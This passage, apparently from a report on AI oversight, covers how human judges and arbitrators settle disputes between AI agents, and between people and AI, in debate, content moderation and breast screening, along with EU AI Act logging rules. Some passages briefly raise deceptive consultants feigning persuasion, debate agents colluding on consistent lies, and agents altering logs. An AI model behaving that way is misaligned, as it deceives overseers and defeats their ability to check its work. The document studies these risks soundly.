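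Each consultant first answers the question alone. In every later turn, it reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise or step the disagreement depends on. It then reconsiders its confidence, either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. The exchange stops when the two agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

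In the delivery example, A and B might discover that they agree on every arrival time and that only B has applied the half-hour allowance. The crux is then whether the contract contains that allowance. If A finds the clause, it can adopt B's answer, whereas in a debate it would have to keep defending its own.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 disagreements over very hard multiple-choice questions, in which exactly one of the two consultants had started with the right answer. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the separate-advice condition, the judge read both consultants' arguments, but neither consultant saw the other's. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over three question sets and both judges.

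| Consultants | Judge alone | Separate advice | Debate | Mediation | Better consultant's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Mediation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. Its advantage over separate advice was smaller, and for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 it did worse than separate advice. An operator who knew which consultant was usually better and always accepted its first answer would have been right in 64.6% of cases, slightly more often than with mediation.

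The benefit of mediation also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, mediation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points for the stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can learn from the conflict itself. They tested no human judges, so it is unclear which method would work better for a person. They also assume that the consultants follow their instructions, but a deceptive consultant could pretend to be persuaded or wait for the honest one to give way.

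### When both sides agree on a falsehood

Mediation ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the GPT-4o-mini judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap, and their figures for this judge imply that roughly 35% of the disputes ended in one. In each of these disputes, one consultant had started with the right answer and must have abandoned it. On the hardest question set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on a wrong answer about six times in ten, and the same judge was right much more often when it read their arguments separately (58.0%) than after mediation (38.6%).

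A short calculation shows why a better judge can hardly repair this. Let T be the share of disputes in which both consultants settle on the truth, D the share in which they still disagree, and q the chance that the judge then picks the right side. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is

T + q·D.

Suppose that mediation ends 60 of 100 disputes in agreement on the truth, 36 in agreement on a falsehood and 4 in continued disagreement. A judge who accepts every agreed answer and guesses in the other 4 disputes would be right in 62 cases on average. Replacing the judge with an expert who is right 90% of the time when the consultants disagree would raise the average only to 63.6, because the expert would decide only 4 disputes. If the expert decided all 100 before the mediation, the average would be 90.

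The operator should therefore keep the consultants' first answers and arguments, as with the agents' private votes in POIROT. A capable human judge can then see who changed sides and check the point that decides the dispute in the raw record. The judge should trust a switch more if the consultant cites a clause in the contract than if it cites only the other consultant's confidence.

When both models believe the same falsehood from the start, there is no disagreement to mediate. Debate can help if the operator assigns one model to argue against the shared answer, whatever that model believes. In the game of Irving and colleagues, agents choose their own answers and have an incentive to disagree because only one can win. The researchers considered rewarding both agents for honesty but warned that the agents could then collude on consistent lies.

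A model assigned to attack the answer it would have given itself may still find nothing wrong with it, especially if it shares its opponent's misreading. Both answers can also be wrong. In the experiments by Khan, Kenton, Carro and Jiang, one of the two was always right, which makes the judge's task easier than it would be in practice. An operator's judge needs to be able to reject both answers and go back to the raw record.

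## Content moderation that sends certain disagreements to people

Content moderation, where a platform decides whether a post may stay online, often has no right answer. The raw record is the post itself, which everyone can read, but people still disagree about it because they weigh free speech and protection from harm differently. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) uses the pattern of disagreement between AI agents to identify such posts and send them to a human.

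### Five agents and one post

All five agents run on the same model, but each has instructions that emphasise a different concern. Each agent gives its reasons and votes to keep or remove the post, without seeing the others' answers. One example is the post "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The table summarises the agents' answers, which come from the slides for an earlier workshop paper, Wawer and Chudziak's *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*.

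| Agent's concern | Main reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | The post dehumanises a group and presents it as a threat | Remove |
| Context | There is no slur, and it reads as a political grievance | Keep |
| Community norms | It fits the pattern of hostile rhetoric in the guidelines | Remove |
| Free expression | It is an opinion about an unnamed group, without a threat | Keep |
| Law | It names no protected group and incites no imminent crime | Keep |

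A majority vote would keep the post. Wawer and Chudziak also measure how similar the reasons are. A program turns each agent's explanation into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

With only two numbers per vector, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the product 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The program then averages over all pairs of agents:

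S = 2/(N(N − 1)) × (sum of the similarities of all pairs).

Five agents form ten pairs, and for this post the similarity between their reasons averages 0.78 across those pairs. This is above the threshold of 0.72, so the reasons count as similar. The verdicts count as the same only if at least four of the five agents vote alike, and here only three do. Wawer and Chudziak call this combination convergent disagreement.

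In a follow-up, Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, assign a default action to each of the four states.

| State | Reasons | Verdicts | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Same | Decide automatically |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Same | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | Look for more context or let the agents discuss again |
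| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | Send the post to a human |

If the risk is high or the law requires it, the system overrides the default and sends the post to a human. If the risk is low and a review is expensive, the system may resolve even a convergent disagreement automatically.

The argument for the last row is that agents who describe a post in the same way but reach opposite verdicts probably differ over values, which more context won't settle. The example fits this argument only partly. One agent read the post as dehumanising and another as a political grievance, yet the average similarity was well above the threshold. Explanations of the same post share a subject and much of their vocabulary, which alone can make their vectors similar. The earlier conversation might also reveal who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak accept that missing context may have contributed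 to the split, and that the agents may have made up their reasons after choosing a verdict.

### How well the states predict human disagreement

The test used Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of posts that keeps each human annotator's rating. Wawer and Chudziak measured human disagreement about a post by the standard deviation of its ratings, scaled between 0 and 1. They chose the threshold of 0.72 on 200 posts and tested the method on 1,000 others, with agents running on GPT-5.4-Nano. The workshop version had used 600 posts and DeepSeek-V3.

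| State | Posts (of 1,000) | Human disagreement | Posts (of 600) | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | 197 | 0.34 | 131 | 0.36 |
| Convergent agreement | 41 | 0.59 | 23 | 0.67 |
| Divergent disagreement | 635 | 0.73 | 361 | 0.76 |
| Convergent disagreement | 127 | 0.81 | 85 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about the posts on which the agents gave similar reasons and opposite verdicts. Among these posts, the agents' signal also correlated most strongly with human disagreement (0.52, compared with 0.38 for divergent disagreement), though the margins of error overlap. The level of human disagreement differed only slightly between the two disagreement states, and in the workshop version the difference could have been due to chance. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* reports a clearer gap, of more than 0.8 standard deviations, between posts on which the agents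 agreed and posts on which they split.

The second row, where agents agreed for similar reasons, deserves more attention than it gets under the routing rule. People disagreed far more about these posts than about posts where agents agreed for different reasons. There are few such posts, but the difference went in the same direction in both tests. The default action for this state is still the least cautious of the four.

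Human disagreement is also an imperfect guide to which posts need a human. Annotators may differ because a post is unclear or because some of them were careless. If informed people would still disagree about a post, sending it to one moderator only produces that moderator's opinion. This may still be the right procedure, because the platform can give the moderator authority and hold someone responsible for the decision. But the test can't show that the decisions would be better. It included no professional moderators, and all its posts were in English and came from one collection.

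### What the reasons add to a count of votes

With five agents and two possible verdicts, the vote can only be 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Four matching votes count as agreement, so every post in the two disagreement states had a 3–2 vote. There were 762 such posts out of 1,000, and they can't be ranked by vote count because they all had the same split.

The workshop version sent both disagreement states to people, so the agents' reasons helped to explain an escalation but did not affect which posts reached a human. The follow-up uses the reasons to select posts, and at first sends people only cases of convergent disagreement. In the larger test, this would have reduced the number of cases sent to people from 762 to 127.

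The four-state method is modestly more accurate than the vote count. Given one post from the most contested quarter and one from the rest, it would rank the contested post higher about 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the vote count and 50% for guessing. A conventional classifier reached 73%, but it needed 200 posts with human ratings for training. In the follow-up's check on 600 posts, routing by state caught 84.5% of the highly contested posts, and 40.1% of the posts it flagged were highly contested. Flagging every post on which the agents' reasons differed caught 91.5%, and 34.7% of its flags were correct. A third of all the posts were highly contested, so neither rule's flags were correct much more often than random flags would be. A platform mainly concerned with not missing contested posts might reasonably prefer to flag by differing reasons alone.

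The advantage disappeared when Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents the same instructions instead of different ones. Different personas hardly reduced correlated errors in *Social Chain of Thought*, but here their purpose was to show whether the verdict changes with the value an agent puts first. That is useful to know even if all five agents misread the same slang.

Majority votes can hide disagreement at an earlier stage too, when developers reduce several annotators' labels to one before training a model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. A model trained on the majority labels was right on about 80% of posts where annotators agreed and 58% of posts where they didn't. Of all the disagreement, 42.6% was between the labels "hateful" and "offensive". A platform could also look at how long a model reasons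 before deciding, since *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that models reason longer about moderation choices that people find difficult.

### Letting models settle the contradiction

*Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* (He, He et al., 2026) describes SIGMA, a system that resolves disagreements without a person. SIGMA normally collects three independent answers. If they are identical, it returns the first. Otherwise, a model compares every pair of answers and labels each pair as support, contradiction or uncertain. SIGMA then has the model reassess one of the most doubtful labels. Next, the system groups compatible answers and picks a representative for each group. One representative challenges another, which replies. A final model reads the arguments and decides, without information on how many agents supported each answer.

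This protects a correct minority. On one multiple-choice question, two agents answered B and one answered G, and SIGMA correctly chose G. Its average accuracy over six sets of questions in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming was 89.4%, compared with 88.5% for the best rival. The challenges also turned some right answers into wrong ones, and the final model had no tools for checking a claim.

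In testing SIGMA, He and colleagues used only tasks with verifiable answers. They note that on open-ended tasks a disagreement may reflect complementary perspectives, and they call for human oversight of consequential decisions. If SIGMA handled the post about "these people", it would return "keep" or "remove", and the platform might never learn that the agents had disagreed. SIGMA therefore suits disputes about facts or calculations better than disputes about what a platform should allow.

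### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that an automatic decision is wrong with probability e, that a wrong decision costs L and that a human review costs c. Deciding automatically then costs e·L on average. If the reviewer is always right, a review pays when

e·L > c, or e > c/L.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) state the same rule in terms of the agent's chance of being right. The agent should act alone only if that chance is at least 1 − c/L. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever the chance is below 75%. Because reviewers also make mistakes, with probability h, a review reduces the expected loss by only (e − h)·L, and the agent should escalate only if that reduction exceeds c.

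An operator can't assume that a model will follow such a rule by itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which are from the same family. Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini overestimated its accuracy by up to 27 percentage points when it judged whether comments were toxic, and underestimated it by up to 38 points when it judged loan applications. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 87% of the time will act when it should escalate.

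Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as a review raised its share of correct choices between acting and escalating only from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length. Training the model to calculate the expected loss raised the share to 100%, but to only about 84% when the prompt no longer stated the accuracy. An ordinary program can do this calculation, so the operator's main task is to estimate e from past cases, separately for each of the four states. On a contested post, a "wrong" decision can only mean one that differs from what the people responsible at the platform would decide.

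In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied a cost rule to moderation. They estimated that a review costs 64% as much as an error, so a review saves money only if the automatic decision is more likely than not to be wrong. They used a small statistical model to predict whether GPT-4o-mini's verdict was right, based on its output. On about 900 cases, this method led to 148 escalations, compared with 331 under the best simple rule. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38.

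Those amounts overstate the saving because the formula credits each caught error twice. It leaves out the cost of missing the error, then subtracts that cost as well. By our calculation from the published figures, both rules caught about 100 of the 150 errors. If we count every review and every missed error once, the total cost is roughly $123 for the new method, $219 for the simple rule and $127 for no review at all. The new method chooses cases much better than the simple rule, but at these prices it saves only about $4 compared with no review.

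The method also distinguishes two reasons for doubt. GPT-4o-mini could label the evidence inconclusive, for example because a transcript was missing, or label the case as not covered by the policy. Bachar and colleagues send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and use the cases the policy doesn't cover to revise it. This is useful because a person with authority over the policy can settle a whole class of disputes with one decision, whereas moderators who judge such posts one by one may decide inconsistently.

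### When reviewers can't keep up

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023, or four million posts a month per reviewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises operators to calculate how many cases an escalation rate would send to people before they adopt it. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts a day, its agents split as often as they did in the test by Wawer and Chudziak, and its staff can review 100 posts a day. If only convergent disagreements go to people, the queue grows by 27 posts a day. If every split vote goes to people, it grows by 662 a day. A real platform would probably have a smaller share of contested posts than the test sample, but it needs to do the same calculation.

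A fixed threshold doesn't account for the queue. When reviewers are fully occupied, each additional case delays the others, and a harmful post stays online while it waits. Lykouris and Weng therefore admit a post for review only if the loss that a review could avoid exceeds the loss from the delay it causes. They estimate the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold rises and falls with the length of the queue.

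To estimate the avoidable loss, they take the expected harm of keeping the post and the expected harm of wrongly removing it, and multiply the smaller of the two by the time the post would be online. This can give priority to posts that don't look borderline. Suppose that half the posts of type A do harm of 0.2 a day, and the other half do as much good. Keeping and removing these posts are equally good decisions, but a wrong decision does little harm, and the expected loss without a review is 0.1 a day. Of type B, 95% of posts do good of 1 a day and 5% do harm of 10. Keeping them all is clearly the better automatic decision, but the expected loss is still 0.5 a day, so reviewers should see type B first.

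Lykouris and Weng assume that a review reveals how harmful a post is. This is plausible for a hidden threat, but less so for a post on which informed people disagree. Their rule also leaves more decisions to the automatic system when the queue is long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, proposes instead that the operator set a maximum review load per reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Pausing is an option for an operator whose own agents create the cases, but hardly for a social network, whose cases come from its users.

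### Random checks of agreed cases

All these rules send people only the cases that look doubtful, so errors the agents agree on stay hidden, as they did with Kohli's judges. Lykouris and Weng point out that a system that learns from reviewers' decisions also gets no feedback on the posts nobody reviewed. It can keep making the same mistake without any sign that something is wrong.

The remedy is to have people check some agreed cases chosen at random. Let e now be the share of agreed cases that are wrong. One random check finds no error with probability 1 − e, and n independent checks all find none with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

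1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

In the earlier example of two checkers whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, 6% of the agreed answers were wrong. With e = 0.06 and n = 37, (1 − e)ⁿ is about 0.10, so checking 37 agreed answers gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. For any error rate e, a 90% chance takes ln(0.1)/ln(1 − e) checks. That is about 24 checks for the 9.1% error rate that Kohli found among unanimous verdicts, and about 229 for an error rate of 1%.

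If 37 checks find no errors, the operator can be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of the agreed cases are wrong, because with a higher error rate, 37 checks would all come back clean less than about one time in ten. A sample this small can reveal a problem, but it can't measure the error rate precisely. Estimating a rate of 6% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 540 checks.

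The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who notices only 80% of them would find errors in 4.8% of cases instead of 6%, and would need 47 checks for the same 90% chance. The operator can measure the share of errors that reviewers notice by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they find, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends.

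Lykouris and Weng argue against reserving a fixed part of the reviewers' time for such labelling, because that time is wasted when urgent cases are waiting. They instead prioritise a post when the system is unsure how to classify posts of its type, and allow only one such post in the queue at a time. This uses the reviewers' time more efficiently, but it depends on the system correctly identifying where it is unsure. Agents that share an error may all be confident, so the operator still needs to send reviewers a small random sample of cases, regardless of the agents' confidence.

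It also makes sense to sample posts where the agents agreed for similar reasons separately from those where they agreed for different reasons. In the test with 1,000 posts, the agents agreed on 238 and gave similar reasons for 41 of those. A single random sample of 37 from the 238 would include only about six of the 41, although people disagreed about the 41 much more than about the rest.

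## Human arbitration in breast screening, and what European law asks

Breast screening offers better evidence than content moderation on how people settle disputes, because a cancer that the readers missed is usually found within a few years. A platform can seldom establish later that a moderator decided a contested post wrongly. In most of the recent screening studies, though, the dispute is between a person and an AI, and only a few studies compare one AI with another.

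### Two readers and an arbitration

The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. In double reading, two trained readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Disagreements go to arbitration, and some centres also review the women whom both readers want to recall. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the process in Germany, where one reader's suspicion is enough to call a consensus conference between both readers and a head radiologist.

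Arbitrators can mistakenly recall a healthy woman, who then has needless worry and tests, or clear a woman who has cancer. The service learns of missed cancers from interval cancers, which appear between two screenings, and from cancers found at the next screening. Some of these cancers were not visible on the earlier image.

An AI that replaces the second reader can trigger an arbitration, just as a human reader can, but it can't take part in the discussion. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system that draws boxes around suspicious areas. It doesn't show the arbitrators how suspicious it rates each area. It also doesn't compare the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, while the arbitrators do so when earlier mammograms are available.

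### How often arbitrators overrule the AI

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran an AI alongside the routine double reading of 10,889 women in Scotland in 2023. The human readers saw its results only after they had reached their own decision. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom they had passed, and arbitrators looked at all of these again. They overruled the AI in 1,290 cases (95.9%) and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra look added about a tenth.

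Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, where people discussed their images and cleared them. The two human readers had agreed on the other seven. In those cases the AI found errors that otherwise only a random check of agreed cases might have found.

Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 overruled flags were right, because the three-year follow-up is still to come. In 54% of these cases the arbitrators saw no notable change since the last mammogram, and in 30% the marked area looked benign. They decided 63% of all the flagged cases within 30 seconds, including three of the 11 cancers. They recalled 0.8% of the women whose cases they decided that fast, compared with 31% where they took more than two minutes. More time would not necessarily have revealed more cancers, since arbitrators probably looked longest at the images that worried them.

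Warren and colleagues provide the follow-up that the Scottish study lacks. Using images and records from two London centres, they followed 45,602 women for 39 months after a screening. One arm used the verdicts of the two original human readers for each woman, and the other replaced the second reader's verdict with the AI's. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases under their centre's normal rules, but their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

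At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the share of women whose readings disagreed rose from 3.9% with two human readers to 9.4% with the AI. At the other centre, arbitrations rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. The AI still saved work because it halved the number of ordinary readings. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 40% if an arbitration takes as long as five readings, although their published counts give closer to a third on that assumption.

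The AI flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall, and the arbitrators rightly overruled it on 2,307 of them (74%). They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed later, so about 4% of the overruled flags were right. Routine screening found 13 of these 93 cancers at the time, 28 appeared between screenings, and the next screening found the other 52.

If the arbitrators had accepted every flag they rejected, they would have recalled about 25 more healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. Among the women they did recall in the AI arm, there were four healthy women for each one with cancer. This makes their caution easier to understand, but arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, 32.4% of the women with interval cancers in the AI arm had been flagged for recall by at least one reader, compared with 15.4%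 in the human arm. After arbitration, the shares recalled were 8.8% and 5.9%. Overall, the two arms found similar shares of cancers and recalled similar numbers of healthy women.

The London figures also show why an operator should count an adjudicator's misses and false alarms separately instead of relying on the share of correct decisions. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without cancer. A pair of arbitrators who never recalled anyone would have been right 93% of the time but missed every disputed cancer.

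### Does it matter who raised the flag?

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in 2021 and 2022, two radiologists and an AI read the images of 54,991 women. A panel discussed the 5,480 women whom at least one of the three had flagged, and recalled 1,348 of them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* breaks down the results by who had flagged the woman. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

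| Who flagged the woman | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women a third as often when only the AI flagged them as when only one radiologist did, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. The panel seems to have demanded more evidence from the AI than from a colleague. The researchers offer another explanation: the AI picks up signs that are less obvious to radiologists, so even a panel that did not distrust the AI might dismiss them. Showing half the panels the same marks without revealing who made them could tell the two explanations apart.

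The panel recalled women more often when two radiologists agreed than when a radiologist and the AI agreed, but those recalls found cancer only a tenth as often. The comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because most of the cancers obvious to both of them were also obvious to the AI, and those women are in the last row. Still, the result fits the principle that agreement is stronger evidence when the readers tend to make different mistakes.

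The Swedish trial found 4% more cancers with one radiologist and the AI as the two readers than with two radiologists. Other studies have had less success. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) lists a 2023 study in which one reader and an AI found 8.12 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.60 for double reading.

### A correct verdict with a box in the wrong place

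Warren and colleagues examined the 93 cancers on which the arbitrators had wrongly overruled the AI, and knew the location of the cancer in 84 cases. In 36 of these, the AI had flagged the right woman because of something else on her images and had not marked the cancer. An arbitrator who examined the marked area and saw nothing suspicious had good reason to reject the flag.

In 24 cases, the clearest losses, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. In 20 more it had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have distracted the arbitrators. In the last four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had found one of the cancers. Judged by verdict alone, the AI was right in all 93 cases, but its evidence supported the verdict in only 48 of the 84 that could be checked.

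The earlier mammograms may have misled the arbitrators in some cases. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A spot that looks the same as it did three years ago seems harmless, and the arbitrators knew that the AI had not seen the older image. Siding with whoever has seen more of the raw record usually makes sense, but here the people who had seen more were wrong.

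Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI should take earlier images into account, name the type of abnormality and give a confidence value for each box. They also suggest telling readers afterwards which flags turned out to be cancer. By the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey trusted the AI "somewhat", and 12 considered it unreliable when earlier images existed.

### Automation bias and the opposite error

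The London arbitrators dismissed 93 of the AI's correct flags, but they also recalled 817 healthy women whom it had flagged. A human reader may have flagged some of those 817 too, so the number doesn't show how often the AI misled anyone. Relying on a machine too readily is called automation bias. In an experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, ten readers judged mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. In 14 of the 60 cases analysed, the AI had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on the images when the AI had wrongly marked nothing.

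In another 14 cases, the AI had marked healthy tissue. With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of these women, compared with 21% without it. Readers may have found it easy to dismiss false alarms. But both changes would also occur if readers had become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, so the experiment probably overstates how much the absence of AI marks misled them.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of the 758 examinations showed cancer. Radiologists with AI support likewise caught fewer cancers (78%, compared with 84% without it) but correctly cleared far more healthy women (85%, compared with 67%). The AI alone caught 69% of cancers and cleared 96% of healthy women, so the radiologists' results were closer to the AI's on both measures when they had its support.

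Large trials show that AI support can still help. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two people read the images. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that, across the trial's 105,934 women, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading caught 73.8%, with the same specificity (the share of healthy women correctly passed). Interval cancers were no more frequent with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

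Timing may affect whether readers trust an AI too much or too little. Chen's readers saw the AI's marks while they were still forming a view, much as Arslan's model auditors read the agents' suspicions before reaching a verdict. The Scottish arbitrators saw the marks only after colleagues had cleared the woman, so they had a human verdict to defend. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists likewise see the AI's results only at the consensus meeting. This protects their first reading from automation bias, but it can't ensure that they consider the AI's flag fairly at the meeting.

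EDITH, a British trial planned for 660,000 women, has begun recruiting and should provide more evidence on arbitration. According to the University of Warwick, which co-leads the trial, a human expert will read every image and standard human arbitration will decide on recalls.

### When algorithms read the same images

Researchers have also run competing products on the same images. AuntMinnie's *Commercial algorithms have varying performance for DBT* describes a Dutch comparison of four algorithms on 16,916 examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images of thin layers of the breast. The comparison measured accuracy as the chance that an algorithm rates a random woman with cancer as more suspicious than a random woman without it. The best two algorithms scored 97.8% and 97.3%, and the worst scored 94.3%. Even algorithms with equal accuracy can flag different women,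 so these figures don't show how often the algorithms disagreed.

The gap between two algorithms' error rates sets a minimum for how often they disagree. If one algorithm catches a share s₁ of cancers and another catches a smaller share s₂, they disagree on at least s₁ − s₂ of the patients with cancer, even if the first catches every cancer the second does. A British comparison of seven commercial algorithms on chest X-rays, summarised by RT Medical, found that they caught between 21% and 78% of lung cancers, so the best and worst at catching cancer disagreed on at least 57% of the patients who had it. The algorithms correctly passed between 59% and 98% of healthy patients, so at least one pair disagreed on at least 39% of those.

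Some of this disagreement may come from the settings rather than from what the algorithms detect. The AI in the Scottish study has four thresholds for recalling a woman. Two copies set to different thresholds would disagree about some women even if they gave every image the same score. A person deciding between them would need both the scores and the thresholds, because the verdicts alone would wrongly suggest that the copies had read the images differently.

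### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties for high-risk AI systems. These systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the safe running of the water supply. The Act applies in Germany and Sweden but doesn't bind the British screening service.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under other articles, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. The log must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched,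 which input led to a match and who verified the result.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers remain aware of it. It does not mention the opposite error of dismissing a correct output, as the London arbitrators did with the 93 cancers.

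For remote biometric identification, Article 14 adds a check similar to double reading. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider the check disproportionate.

If the two people disagree, the organisation can't act on the match, so the rule works without an arbitrator. It protects people from false matches but does nothing about matches the system misses. The protection is also weaker if both people tend to make the same mistakes, which could easily happen when they look at the same pair of faces with the same high match score displayed.

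These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The legislators did not write either article for disputes between two AI systems. Suppose components A and B at the waterworks are separate high-risk systems and disagree about the pump. Each must keep a log, but Article 12 doesn't require the two logs to use the same clock or event names, so a person may struggle to compare them. The problem is worse for biometric systems. If two of them search for the same face and only one finds a match, the specific minimum logging requirement for biometric systems covers only that system's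 input, although the operator would need both inputs to investigate the dispute.

Article 14 would let an overseer override A or B, but it does not determine who decides if each system has its own overseer. If A and B are parts of one system, the duties apply to the whole system, and no provision expressly requires it to show that its parts disagreed. One could argue that an overseer can't interpret a verdict of "normal operation" correctly without knowing that A reported a fault. That argument seems sensible, but an operator shouldn't rely on the law to require this disclosure. Its own rules can require that the overseer see both reports and that one named person decide.

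### What may carry over to disputes between AIs

Marking the exact place on the image should transfer well to disputes between AI systems. Components can cite the log entry behind each claim, and a human can then reject a correct verdict that rests on the wrong evidence, or look further before rejecting it. Follow-up should also transfer, since an operator can record every warning that a human overruled and check months later what happened, as Warren and colleagues did with the 93 cancers.

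The rates at which arbitrators overruled the AI probably won't carry over to disputes between AI systems. They depend on how rare cancer is and on where the vendor set the threshold. They may also reflect a preference for a colleague's judgement, which can't arise in the same way when both sides are machines. The arbitrator might instead favour the more familiar product or the better-written report, but none of these studies tested that.

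Arbitrators also have advantages that other adjudicators often lack. They are trained to do the same work as the readers, and they can usually examine all the images in a minute or two. Readers cannot alter a mammogram the way agents with administrator rights can sometimes alter a log. Two copies of one model are also likely to make more similar errors than a person and an AI, so disputes between copies will expose fewer mistakes. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but a wrong decision about a log may have no visible consequence, and then the operator will discover it only by checking.
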